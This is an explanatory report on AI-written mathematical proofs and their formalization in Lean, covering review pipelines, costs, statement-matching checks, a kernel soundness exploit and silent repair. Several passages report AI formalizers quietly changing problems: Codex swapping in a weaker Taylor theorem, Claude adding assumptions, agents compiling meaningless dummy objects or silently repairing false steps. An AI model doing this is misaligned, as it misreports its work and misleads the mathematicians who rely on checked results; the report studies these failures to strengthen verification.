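One agent first turns the paper into a dependency graph of its definitions and results. A second agent then goes through the graph, starting with the results that the others rely on. It checks whether the graph matches the paper, whether each statement has only one sensible reading, and whether the statement is true and the proof establishes it. The agent may mark a result as wrong only if it finds a counterexample that meets the paper's assumptions. If the only counterexamples are trivial cases that any reader would exclude, it adds a condition instead. A third agent proposes repairs, another checks them, and the human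 author decides on any repair that would substantively change a main result. The system writes the formal statements and fills in their proofs only after this review.

The developers' main example is one of their own statistics papers, about the effect of a treatment when unobserved noise takes extreme values. Five of its seven results were false as printed. One of the false results, Proposition 3.3, gave a formula for the treatment effect. Its proof replaced the outcome that people would have under treatment with the average outcome of the people who actually received it. That is valid only if treated and untreated people with the same noise would, on average, respond to the treatment in the same way, and the paper's assumptions didn't guarantee this. The reviewing agent constructed an example that satisfied every assumption, but where the formula gives an effect of 3/2 instead of the true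 3/4.

Three of the other failed results relied on Proposition 3.3, but their proofs also contained other errors. The fifth was a separate lemma about a rate of convergence. The authors accepted weaker versions of the failed results, and the system then proved all seven results in Lean, with no `sorry`. One proof relies on a published result that the system assumed.

Four more problems came up while the system was writing the Lean statements, all of them ambiguities in the paper rather than false results. One was whether a constant in an assumption could depend on the sample size. A reader can easily miss this because both readings are sensible, but writing the assumption in Lean requires choosing between "there is a constant that works for every sample size" and "for every sample size there is a constant that works". The earlier review had settled 94 other ambiguities but missed these four.

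In this example, reading the paper was enough to find the false results before the system wrote any of its roughly 26,000 lines of Lean. Writing the formal statements revealed ambiguities that the reading had missed. If the system had started with Lean, it would have begun by trying to prove false statements.

The developers have published results for only three papers, all of which they wrote themselves. In the second, on optimal transport, all twelve results were correct as printed. In the third, on neural causal models, 15 of 29 results needed some revision, and two minor ones were false and could not be repaired without changing the claim. The developers knew what they had meant in each paper, so they could answer the system's questions and judge its repairs. With an AI-written draft, there may be nobody who can do that. Whoever posed the problem can say what the main theorem should mean,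 but perhaps not what a lemma invented by the AI was supposed to mean.

### Pseudo-formalization

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues propose a method halfway between reading a proof and formalizing it. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, still in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, conclusion and proof, and lists the other modules it uses. No module may depend on itself through other modules, which rules out circular arguments.

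A model then checks each module separately. Its input includes the premises and conclusions of the modules that this one relies on. It assumes those conclusions are true, so it only has to decide whether the module's proof establishes its own conclusion. Another model collects the objections, discards those too minor for the purpose, and gives a verdict on the whole proof. The system can repeat the process several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

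A solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how restating a lemma where it is used helps a checker find errors. An early lemma proves that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies only the first condition. In a long proof, the two statements may be pages apart, and a reader may remember the early lemma as stronger than it was. The checker caught the error in the rewritten proof, where the exact statement of the early lemma appears next to the argument that uses it.

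The developers tested the method on the 16 solutions they had selected from First Proof's June round. The referees had identified 24 errors in these solutions. With GPT-5.5, one run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors and a single judge found 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of each method's objections were correct. Repeating the checks raised pseudo-formalization's figure to 71% but barely helped the single judge. These are percentages of individual errors, so they aren't comparable with OSVerify's catch rates, which are percentages of whole proofs. The set had only three correct proofs, so the test provides very little evidence about false rejections.

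Errors in full research papers were harder to catch. The developers collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. Both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight runs with the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini. Pseudo-formalization found more of them than the single judge did and raised fewer objections that matched no listed error. Some of those objections may have been correct, because the list includes only errors that the authors had disclosed.

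Pseudo-formalization can also propose the errors that OSVerify's validator checks. On Hard2Verify, with false rejections capped at 5%, this combination had a catch rate of 94.4%, compared with 84.7% when OSVerify used its own proposer.

The method has two advantages for someone who plans to formalize the proof later. It works on mathematics that Mathlib doesn't cover yet, and its modules resemble the nodes of a Lean blueprint, so they could help in planning the skeleton. But no proof assistant checks the modules, so a proof that passes may still be wrong. The rewriting can also change the argument. An optional step compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects any differences, but a model does the comparing. If the rewriting model fixes a false step without reporting it and the comparison misses the change, the checker will approve a proof that the original author didn't write.

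## What does formalization cost, and what is lost when an error is found late?

In the best-documented cases of 2026, AI agents took about 15 to 80 hours to formalize research-level results. Reported prices for finished formalizations ranged from $190 to $1,200. A late error doesn't waste all of that work, because definitions and true lemmas can be reused.

### Anderson's problem

The most complete record comes from commutative algebra. In 2014 D. D. Anderson asked whether every "weakly quasi-complete" ring is also "quasi-complete". Both properties concern sequences of ideals (subsets of a ring, such as the multiples of 6 among the whole numbers) in which each ideal is contained in the one before. In a quasi-complete ring, the ideals eventually come as close as you like to the part they all share. In a weakly quasi-complete ring, this has to hold only when the ideals share nothing but zero.

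In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the question to Rethlas, the proof-writing agent with a separate referee. After about 45 minutes, Rethlas answered no and gave a counterexample. It had found a 2006 theorem by David Jensen about which rings have a given ring as their completion, and applied it to the ring of power series in x, y and z with x² = yz. The referee accepted the proof.

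A second agent, Archon, then formalized the proof in about 80 hours, roughly a hundred times as long as Rethlas had taken to find it, and produced 19,448 lines of Lean in 42 files. The draft had small gaps but no fatal error, so this is how much work it took to formalize a proof that works.

Rethlas's own argument accounts for less than half of the code. Archon also formalized results from six earlier papers, and Jensen's construction alone takes up about 15,000 lines. Rethlas could cite Jensen's theorem in a sentence. Jensen builds the ring in infinitely many stages. The papers contain only the instruction to define the stages recursively and take unions, so whoever writes the code has to work out all the bookkeeping. Archon could have avoided most of this work by declaring Jensen's theorem as an axiom, but the result would then have depended on a paper that no computer had checked.

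Archon used about 70% of the weekly quota on each of three $200-a-month Claude Max subscriptions, or about $100 of subscription time. Paying per call costs much more. Archon also formalized OpenAI's proofs of problems 4 and 6 from the first round of First Proof. Problem 4 took 50 hours and cost about $1,200, and problem 6 took 30 hours and cost about $750. At the same hourly rate, the Anderson formalization would have cost about $2,000.

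Humans helped only by downloading paywalled papers. Ju and colleagues estimate that an expert writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day, so one person would need 80 to 130 working days to write the same amount of code.

### Wrong turns with a correct proof

Archon's first attempt at Jensen's construction failed. It used Zorn's lemma, which shows that a maximal object exists without building it, but the proof needs control over every stage of the construction. Archon also assumed that any set smaller than the set of real numbers is countable. That is the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. Later algebraic steps failed because they needed size bounds that weren't available. Archon worked out the cause itself, replaced the construction with an explicit recursion, and rewrote a group of interdependent files over several sessions.

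Ju and colleagues don't report how many hours this took. Reviewing Rethlas's draft more carefully wouldn't have saved that time, because the mistake wasn't in the draft.

They also tested how much a human hint helps. When three proof obligations remained, all about showing that a certain ring has unique factorization, they copied the project and let both copies continue. The copy given a human-written proof plan finished in 2 hours and 12 minutes, while the copy without one took 3 hours and 43 minutes. Archon borrowed some intermediate facts from the plan but kept to its own approach and didn't follow the plan's main idea, which relied on theory that Mathlib lacks. This was a single pair of runs, and the times don't include writing the plan, which is several pages long.

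A much shorter hint helped more on First Proof's problem 4. Archon had stalled on a step about the roots of a polynomial because it was trying to use a complex analysis theorem that Mathlib doesn't have. A supervisor told it to use Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots, and Archon finished the step within an hour.

### Short proofs and very long ones

Short proofs of well-known mathematics now take very little time to formalize. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex took 10 minutes to formalize the standard derivation of two formulas for approximating derivatives on a grid.

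Their next example shows that formalization takes much longer when Mathlib lacks theory the proof needs. A proof about the conjugate gradient method, a way to solve large systems of equations, had 11 lemmas and theorems. Claude proved eight in three hours but couldn't prove the other three, which depended on the missing theory. Aristotle, a specialized proof agent, took six more hours to prove those.

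*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, in three runs costing $189, $257 and $624. In *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), formalizing 20 papers on optimization took between 11 million and 275 million tokens per paper. A paper's length was a poor guide to its token use. One 43-page paper took 80 million tokens, while a 21-page paper took 242 million.

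The longest formalization so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean over 11 days in August 2026, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They produced about six billion output tokens. The model was internal and has no public price, but at the $30 per million output tokens that Zhang and colleagues use for GPT-5.5, the output alone would cost about $180,000.

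| Result formalized | Source | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grid formulas | Tekriwal and colleagues | 10 minutes | – |
| Conjugate gradient convergence | Tekriwal and colleagues | 9 hours | – |
| Erdős problem 1196 | Zhang and colleagues | 16 agent-hours | $189 |
| Four theorems from a paper on an Erdős–Graham problem | Zhang and colleagues | 21 agent-hours | $257 |
| Erdős problems 164 and 1217 | Zhang and colleagues | 71 agent-hours | $624 |
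| First Proof problem 6 | Ju and colleagues | 30 hours | $750 |
| First Proof problem 4 | Ju and colleagues | 50 hours | $1,200 |
| Anderson's problem | Ju and colleagues | 80 hours | 70% of a week's quota on three $200-a-month plans |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens |

Formalizing a paper still uses far more AI quota than reviewing one. According to *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for economics and computation, formalizing one paper uses about a week's quota on OpenAI's highest subscription tier. Liu estimated that reviewing a paper uses less than a tenth of a weekly quota.

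These figures mostly describe projects that succeeded. Fiducia's *Claude vs student Rocq proof* describes a failed one in the proof assistant Rocq. It cost about $3,000 and took four days and more than 3,000 compilation cycles. Claude wrote about 1,000 lines of sound groundwork, but the final step never compiled.

### How fast the cost is falling

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a rule of thumb from 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a person 40 hours. OpenAI formalized its 166-page paper in 17 hours. At the 2005 rate, that would take a person 6,640 hours, or 132,800 if, as Cook guesses, a research page is 20 times as hard.

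The cost of formalization has therefore fallen greatly since 2005, but these numbers don't give a yearly rate because the proofs and the ways of paying differ. For example, Milikić and colleagues ran all their GPT-5.5 experiments with LeanFlow on one month of a $200 subscription. The same experiments would have cost a different amount if they had paid per call.

The cleanest comparison is between two versions of LeanMarathon working on the Erdős–Graham paper. The earlier version ran for about twelve days, restarted about eight times, and proved none of the four theorems. The version in the table finished in about three days. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to two design changes. The agent that repairs the skeleton can now read the original proof, and the proof-writing agents can no longer give up on a lemma because its proof looks too long. Formalization can therefore become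 much faster without a better model.

### People working with AI

Older AI tools made people more accurate but not measurably faster. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), seven people each formalized six proofs, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of a correct formalization by 30 percentage points. They added an estimated 7 minutes per problem, but the uncertainty ranged from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost. The study predates the widespread use of coding agents, so it is weak evidence about current tools.

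*Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a student's account from UW PLSE, a programming languages group at the University of Washington, is closer to current practice. The student had already submitted a conference paper on rounding numbers and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize its eight theorems. Claude formalized the first few in under an hour. Then the student noticed that it had added assumptions to some of the theorems and asked it to remove them.

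Claude tried to prove that the assumptions followed from the paper's own, got stuck several times, and gave up. It found a counterexample only when the student suggested a different helper lemma. The paper hadn't fully defined one kind of rounding. The student fixed the definition and excluded one number format, but Claude then found a second counterexample, which called for a new assumption. By then the work had taken half a workday and produced nearly 2,000 lines of Lean. The whole project took nearly two workdays, produced more than 5,000 lines, and used over a third of a weekly token limit.

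The student concluded that autoformalization goes smoothly only if the written proofs are correct and spell out their helper lemmas. Claude spent most of its time uncovering problems in the definitions. The student and the coauthors had missed these problems, though a reader looking for undefined cases might have found them sooner.

### What a late error costs

An error found late wastes the agent time spent on steps that only the wrong argument needed. For a proof like First Proof's problem 4, the loss could reach the full $1,200 if the error turned up at the very end and nothing was reusable.

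When a statement changes, any proof that uses it may stop compiling. LeanMarathon keeps a finished proof if it still compiles after a repair, and otherwise replaces the whole proof with a placeholder. In the run on Erdős problems 164 and 1217, it threw out finished proofs 12 times while proving 103 new lemmas and theorems. One design change broke four finished proofs.

Informal review would have prevented only some of that rework. LeanMarathon repaired 32 defective regions in this run, of which 26 came from its own translation and six from gaps in the paper.

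How much code is useless also depends on the project's purpose. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues told Theo that a correct proof that took a different route from the paper's would be "useless" and that they would delete it, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true would keep it.

Agents can spend a long time on a lemma that has no proof. In Paper2Lean, the agents may add a missing assumption only after repeated failures, and only if the planning agent has identified what is missing. This rule stops them from making hard theorems easier, but it also means they always fail several times on a lemma with a missing assumption before they can correct it.

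Supervising a run can take very little human time. A mathematician spent about twenty minutes a day checking Archon's First Proof runs. Dealing with a false lemma takes more, because someone has to understand the counterexample and decide how to change the mathematics. The rounding student had to consult a coauthor and was "surprisingly exhausted" after the two days.

**Public correction** is a cost only if somebody publishes the proof before finding the error, as OpenAI did with the three manuscripts it withdrew. By then, readers may have relied on the result. The *EconCSLib* project found no fatal mistakes in the papers it formalized, but it did find incorrect proofs of true theorems, and the AI found new proofs for them. The project predicts that checking at scale will leave researchers "drowning in errata".

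### What survives

When an error is found late, the definitions are usually still usable, and so are general lemmas that are true whether or not the main argument works. If the last step of Rethlas's proof, which shows that its ring has a bad quotient, had been wrong, the 15,000 lines on Jensen's construction would still have been a valid formalization of a published theorem. They would no longer have been part of an answer to Anderson's question, but another project could have used them.

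When Zhang and colleagues moved on to Erdős problems 164 and 1217, LeanMarathon reused all 59 definitions, lemmas and theorems from its finished formalization of problem 1196 without changing them. *PaperFormalizer* keeps reusable results in a personal library for each author, partly to allow this kind of reuse.

Some of the work from failed attempts can be reused. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem at first lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively, and Anthropic had to switch to a different platform. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, came from those failed attempts. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the failed work this represents, so we don't know what share was wasted.

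### Why a stuck formalizer can't easily tell a false lemma from a hard one

When a proof attempt fails, Lean shows only an unfinished goal, whether the lemma is false, like the one about irrational sums, or merely hard. The failure is some evidence that the lemma is false, and it is stronger evidence the better the prover is. Suppose 10 of 100 lemmas are false. If the prover can prove 90% of the true ones in a day, 19 lemmas remain, and 10 of them (53%) are false. If it can prove only 40% of the true ones, 64 remain, and just 16% are false. In an area that Mathlib barely covers, nobody knows the prover's success rate in advance, so it's hard to tell how likely an unproved lemma is to be false.

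In several of the cases above, agents stalled on statements that were true. Archon's polynomial step was true but needed another method, and the three conjugate gradient results needed theory that Mathlib lacked. LeanMarathon also tried to formalize OpenAI's work on unit distances. Theo had declared two earlier results as axioms for that work, but LeanMarathon forbids axioms, so it filled in the missing number theory with dummy objects that compiled but meant nothing. Later steps needed the real objects and stalled.

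To catch false lemmas early, LeanMarathon's agents look for a counterexample before trying to prove a lemma, using small numbers and extreme cases where possible. One estimate turned out to imply that 1 ≤ 0. An agent may report a lemma as blocked only if it can point to a specific defect, such as a counterexample or a missing assumption. An earlier rule also let agents give up when they expected a proof to exceed a fixed number of lines, and they misused this option.

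Agents on the Fermat project usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false statements early, but the checks didn't settle every case. On the third day, one agent found that its planned proof of a statement relied on a false claim. It dropped the plan but noted that the statement might still be true.

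A search for counterexamples can also fail because there is nothing to find. For example, the standard axioms don't decide Archon's assumption about countable sets, so no search could have produced a proof or a counterexample.

Stuck agents may also change the problem. When Codex couldn't prove Taylor's theorem for several variables, it substituted the one-variable version. Tekriwal and colleagues had to remind it that marking the missing proof with `sorry` was better. If nobody had noticed the substitution, the failed attempt would have looked like a success.

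### Is it like fixing software late?

Software engineers have long held that a defect found late costs far more to fix than one found early. Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) popularized the claim that fixing an error after delivery can cost 100 times as much as fixing it while writing the requirements. That ratio was for large projects, and for small ones it was closer to 5.

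Later work has not supported this as a general law. Laurent Bossavit, in *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, traced the citations behind the claim and found that much of the evidence was old, thin or misreported. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing problems in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort. All the projects used a disciplined development method with frequent reviews, so the effect may still exist in less careful projects.

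The work needed to fix an error in a formalization depends less on how much time has passed than on how much of the code relied on the false step. We therefore can't assume that a late error takes 100 times as much work to fix as an early one. Lean also makes some late repairs easier than they would be in ordinary software, because it reports every proof that stops compiling after a change.

No published study seems to have measured how much work AI systems or people have wasted formalizing wrong AI-written proofs. To measure this, someone would have to formalize a batch of unreviewed drafts, record the time spent on each until an error appeared, and separate errors in the draft from errors in the translation. Until then, anyone calculating when review saves more time than it takes has to assume a figure for the wasted work.

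## What does a passed formal check say about the proof that was written first?

When an AI-written paper comes with Lean code that compiles, the successful compilation shows only that the formal statement has a proof. It does not show that this statement is the intended theorem or that the written proof is correct.

Even the claim that the code proves its own statement needs some care when an AI wrote the code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions to ask in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

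1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it really prove the statement it appears to prove?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs?

For many papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet answered all four questions, although Buzzard had no reason to think the code would fail the tests.

### Reading the statement

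Buzzard gives a Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The definition still compiles, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile, but it has no valid proof.

Somebody would discover that mistake when they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is worse, because the proof then succeeds. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), the record of Lean's forum, a user asked for comments on a project that compiled and relied only on the standard axioms. Martin Dvořák unfolded its definitions and found that the main result was that the set of the first ten primes equals itself.

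According to Buzzard, around 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. He also reports 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Some of the code proves intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before it had finished some of the formalizations. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra from 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mastodon, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

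A Lean expert can usually compare a short statement with a paper quickly, but some statements are very long because they need definitions that Mathlib lacks. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the groups from which finite groups are built. The statement is in Tau Ceti, a library in which humans review the plans and AIs write all the code, as Reservoir's *Tau Ceti* explains. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

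He thinks Axiom's code, which proves the statement, is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If the definition of a sporadic group were slightly wrong, the list would probably omit a real group, and the theorem would be false, so it could not be proved. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem could be true for the wrong reason, and the proof would still compile.

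*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that finds the parts of a project that a person has to read. It starts from a chosen theorem and collects everything the theorem's statement mentions, along with whatever each collected definition uses. It leaves out anything that appears only in the proof of a theorem, because a lemma used in a proof can't change the theorem's meaning. It keeps all of the project's axioms and treats Mathlib and Lean's standard library as trusted.

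The table shows how many definitions and theorems remain for some of the main results they tested.

| Project | Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem | Classical version | 1,963 | 5 |
| Prime number theorem | Medium-strength version | 309 | 1 |
| Brownian motion | The constructed process is Brownian | 227 | 14 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | `Wiles_Frey` | 25 | 16 |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | Random oracle composition | 9 | 8 |

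The tool removed an average of 94% to 99% of the items in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, compared with 27.3% in the XMSS project, which consists mostly of definitions. These percentages don't measure reading time, since even one remaining definition may be hard to check.

Lean Atlas doesn't certify that the lemmas it leaves out mean what they should. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore them, but checking whether the code follows the written proof requires comparing them with the paper. The user can add them as targets, but would then have to do much of the reading that leaving them out had saved.

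Relying on AI to check that a formalization matches the original text has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of these checks. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. Meta's paper reported that the system had formalized 56% of its target statements, but McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error.

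### Compiling the code and checking what it proves

Many AI-written proofs fail at the second question. In a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2025), Jason Rute suggests that advice for amateurs should begin with making sure the code compiles, because it often doesn't.

Very large projects are hard to compile. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the result until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which he could compile it.

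Lean code that compiles today may not compile under a later version of Lean. *The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that the site cites as proof of its claims. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, although nobody had changed them. A formalization should therefore come with a record of the Lean version it needs.

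The third question is necessary because code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. `#print axioms` reveals any `sorry` or added axiom, but not a redefined term, which can change the meaning of a statement that looks right.

*Comparator* carries out the strictest check in Lean's manual, comparing a claimed solution with a trusted file that states the theorem. The user lists which theorems to compare and which axioms the solution may use, according to the tool's page on Reservoir. Lean's manual uses "malicious" for code that tricks the user or exploits bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends Comparator for all of them.

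Comparator can't check whether the trusted file states the right theorem. The Lech paper's Lean statement is in a folder called `ComparatorChallenges`. A correct proof of Corollary 5.4 would pass, but the conjecture would still have no formal proof.

### Bugs in Lean itself

Buzzard's last question is about Lean's kernel. A bug there could make Lean accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The code contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

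de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. De Moura created Lean. For certain nested data types, the kernel failed to check one of the arguments, so a definition that made no sense could get through and lead to a proof of `False`. The part of Lean that processes ordinary code would have rejected the definition, but the exploit used code that passed it directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` on July 28, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after that report.

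One protection against such bugs is to recheck the proof with an independently written kernel. The main one, nanoda, had also accepted the Collatz "disproof", but only in a week-old version with a different bug, which its developers had fixed shortly before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. The exploit needed two unrelated bugs to get past both kernels, so a second kernel does help if both are up to date. When an OpenAI researcher later used a cybersecurity model to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught every exploit the model found.

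By October, rechecking had become much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that checks a proof with Lean's own kernel, a hardened version of it, and four other kernels. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also wrote a formal proof that con-leche is consistent. That proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking, but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into a working program, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

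The very large AI-written projects are the hardest to recheck. Con-leche checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. But de Moura reports that one project already exceeds 50 million lines, and that the current way of running outside kernels doesn't scale to projects that large.

Checking a proof with more kernels also doesn't make its statement any more likely to be right. All six kernels accepted Artificial Wasteland's 26 files. But when AI agents compared the files with the website's descriptions of them, they found 13 places where the website claimed more than the code proved, and 20 smaller or less certain cases.

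*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that, within a year of the post, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

If the code passes all four tests, the theorem is true, but the written proof still needs its own check, as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow shows. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution to these equations can blow up in finite time when a force acts on the fluid, and released a Lean version with it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts this among the projects that made formalization widely known in 2026.

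Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autoformalization and argue that OpenAI's code does not achieve the harder one, which is to translate a whole text faithfully. They give two passages where the code and the paper differ.

One passage in the paper is about solving an equation on a torus, a square with its opposite edges joined. Given a function F, the task is to find a function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. According to the paper, controlling the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 is enough to control those of φ up to order m. The closest Lean theorem assumes control of F up to order m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's claim.

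The paper's count of four extra derivatives is easy to check. F can be written as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 controlled derivatives, the size of each wave is at most a constant times |k|^−(m+4). Solving the equation multiplies this by at most a constant times |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves |k|^−3 up to a constant. In two dimensions such a sum converges whenever the power of |k| is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof requires a fifth, which leaves |k|^−4.

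The paper's claim is therefore correct, but it is stronger than the claim in the code, so Lean didn't check it. The main theorem evidently doesn't need the stronger claim, because OpenAI's Lean proof works without it.

The other passage differs more. It is part of an argument that two solutions of the equations must have the same velocity. Both versions bound an integral involving the difference in pressure. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference in velocity, whereas Lean's also depends on how quickly that difference changes in space. The paper uses a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operation, together with an inequality that introduces the dependence on the rate of change. So if the paper had misapplied the theorem, the Lean proof would not have revealed it.

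Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is true. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly. Finding mismatches can be quick if you know where to look. When Bastounis and colleagues directed GPT-6 Astra to each passage and asked for discrepancies, it described them in a little over three minutes, though confirming them by hand took much more work.

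### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that builds on an example about a hidden assumption. They summarize the theorem by saying that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem.

A textbook considers a polynomial equation with a parameter n and several unknowns. It defines n₀ as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial if n₀ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then n₀ and r don't exist, and the statement has no meaning to formalize.

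Lean may accept a translation even then. The equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so n₀ does not exist. But Lean's usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets n₀ = 0 and r = 1, and the identity compiles.

The theorem says that if the equation may have nine or more unknowns, no program can always tell whether n₀ exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general way to tell whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, shows how to encode a program as an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Then n₀ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding that is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on one given input, and no program can solve even the halting problem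 in general. Bastounis and colleagues make the question harder still, without limit, by adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n₀.

The theorem applies to a translator that must handle every text and always return either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. Practical formalizers don't have to meet that standard. They can ask the author what was meant or give up on a difficult passage. They can also write "n₀ exists" into the code as something still to prove, without deciding whether it is true. Mathlib has a function for this, `Nat.find`, which returns the smallest natural number with a given property but requires a proof that one exists.

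No program can decide in general whether a mathematical statement has a proof, either, yet automated provers are useful. So the theorem is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises a perfect translator, but it is little help in predicting how often a translator will fail on ordinary papers. It also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, because the meaning of those passages was clear and the formalizer still proved something else.

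The example is more useful as a warning about default values. Lean also defines 1/0 as 0, so a formal statement can be true in a case where the written one makes no sense.

### Silent repair

*Silent repair* happens when a formalizer fills a gap or replaces a false step in the Lean code and nobody corrects the written proof. The false lemma about √2 + √3 and the wrongly factored polynomial were small examples. Bastounis and colleagues explain why this is likely. The AI reads the written proof, writes some Lean code, and revises it until Lean accepts it as a proof of the formal statement. This procedure doesn't test whether the code keeps the original reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

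A better formalizer silently repairs more false steps. Suppose that 100 drafts all state true theorems, but 40 of the written proofs contain a false step. A formalizer succeeds with all 60 correct drafts. If it can also find its own proofs for 4 of the 40 flawed drafts, about 6% of the drafts that pass are flawed. If it can find its own proofs for 36 of them, the share is almost 38%. The weaker formalizer fails on most of the flawed drafts, and somebody might then look at the false steps.

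The code may differ from the paper even when the paper's proof had no error to repair. In another test, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a correct proof about symmetric matrices that began by changing to a more convenient coordinate system. ChatGPT left out that step and returned a shorter proof, which was also correct. Anyone reviewing a list of differences will have to separate harmless changes like this one from corrections of errors.

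Silent repair harms readers who study the written proof to understand why the theorem is true or to learn a method they can use elsewhere, though not people who only want to use the theorem. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. If the written proof is wrong, a reader like Friedman has to find the error and then reconstruct an argument from the code, which may be thousands or even millions of lines long.

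The harm can also spread to later work. A mathematician may use a lemma from the paper in another informal proof, believing that Lean has checked it. Anyone who applied OpenAI's torus estimate to a function with only four extra derivatives would be relying on the paper's argument alone. That estimate is right, but a lemma that the formalizer had replaced because it was false would look just as trustworthy. Bastounis and colleagues add that wrong proofs in the literature could harm future AI systems that train on it.

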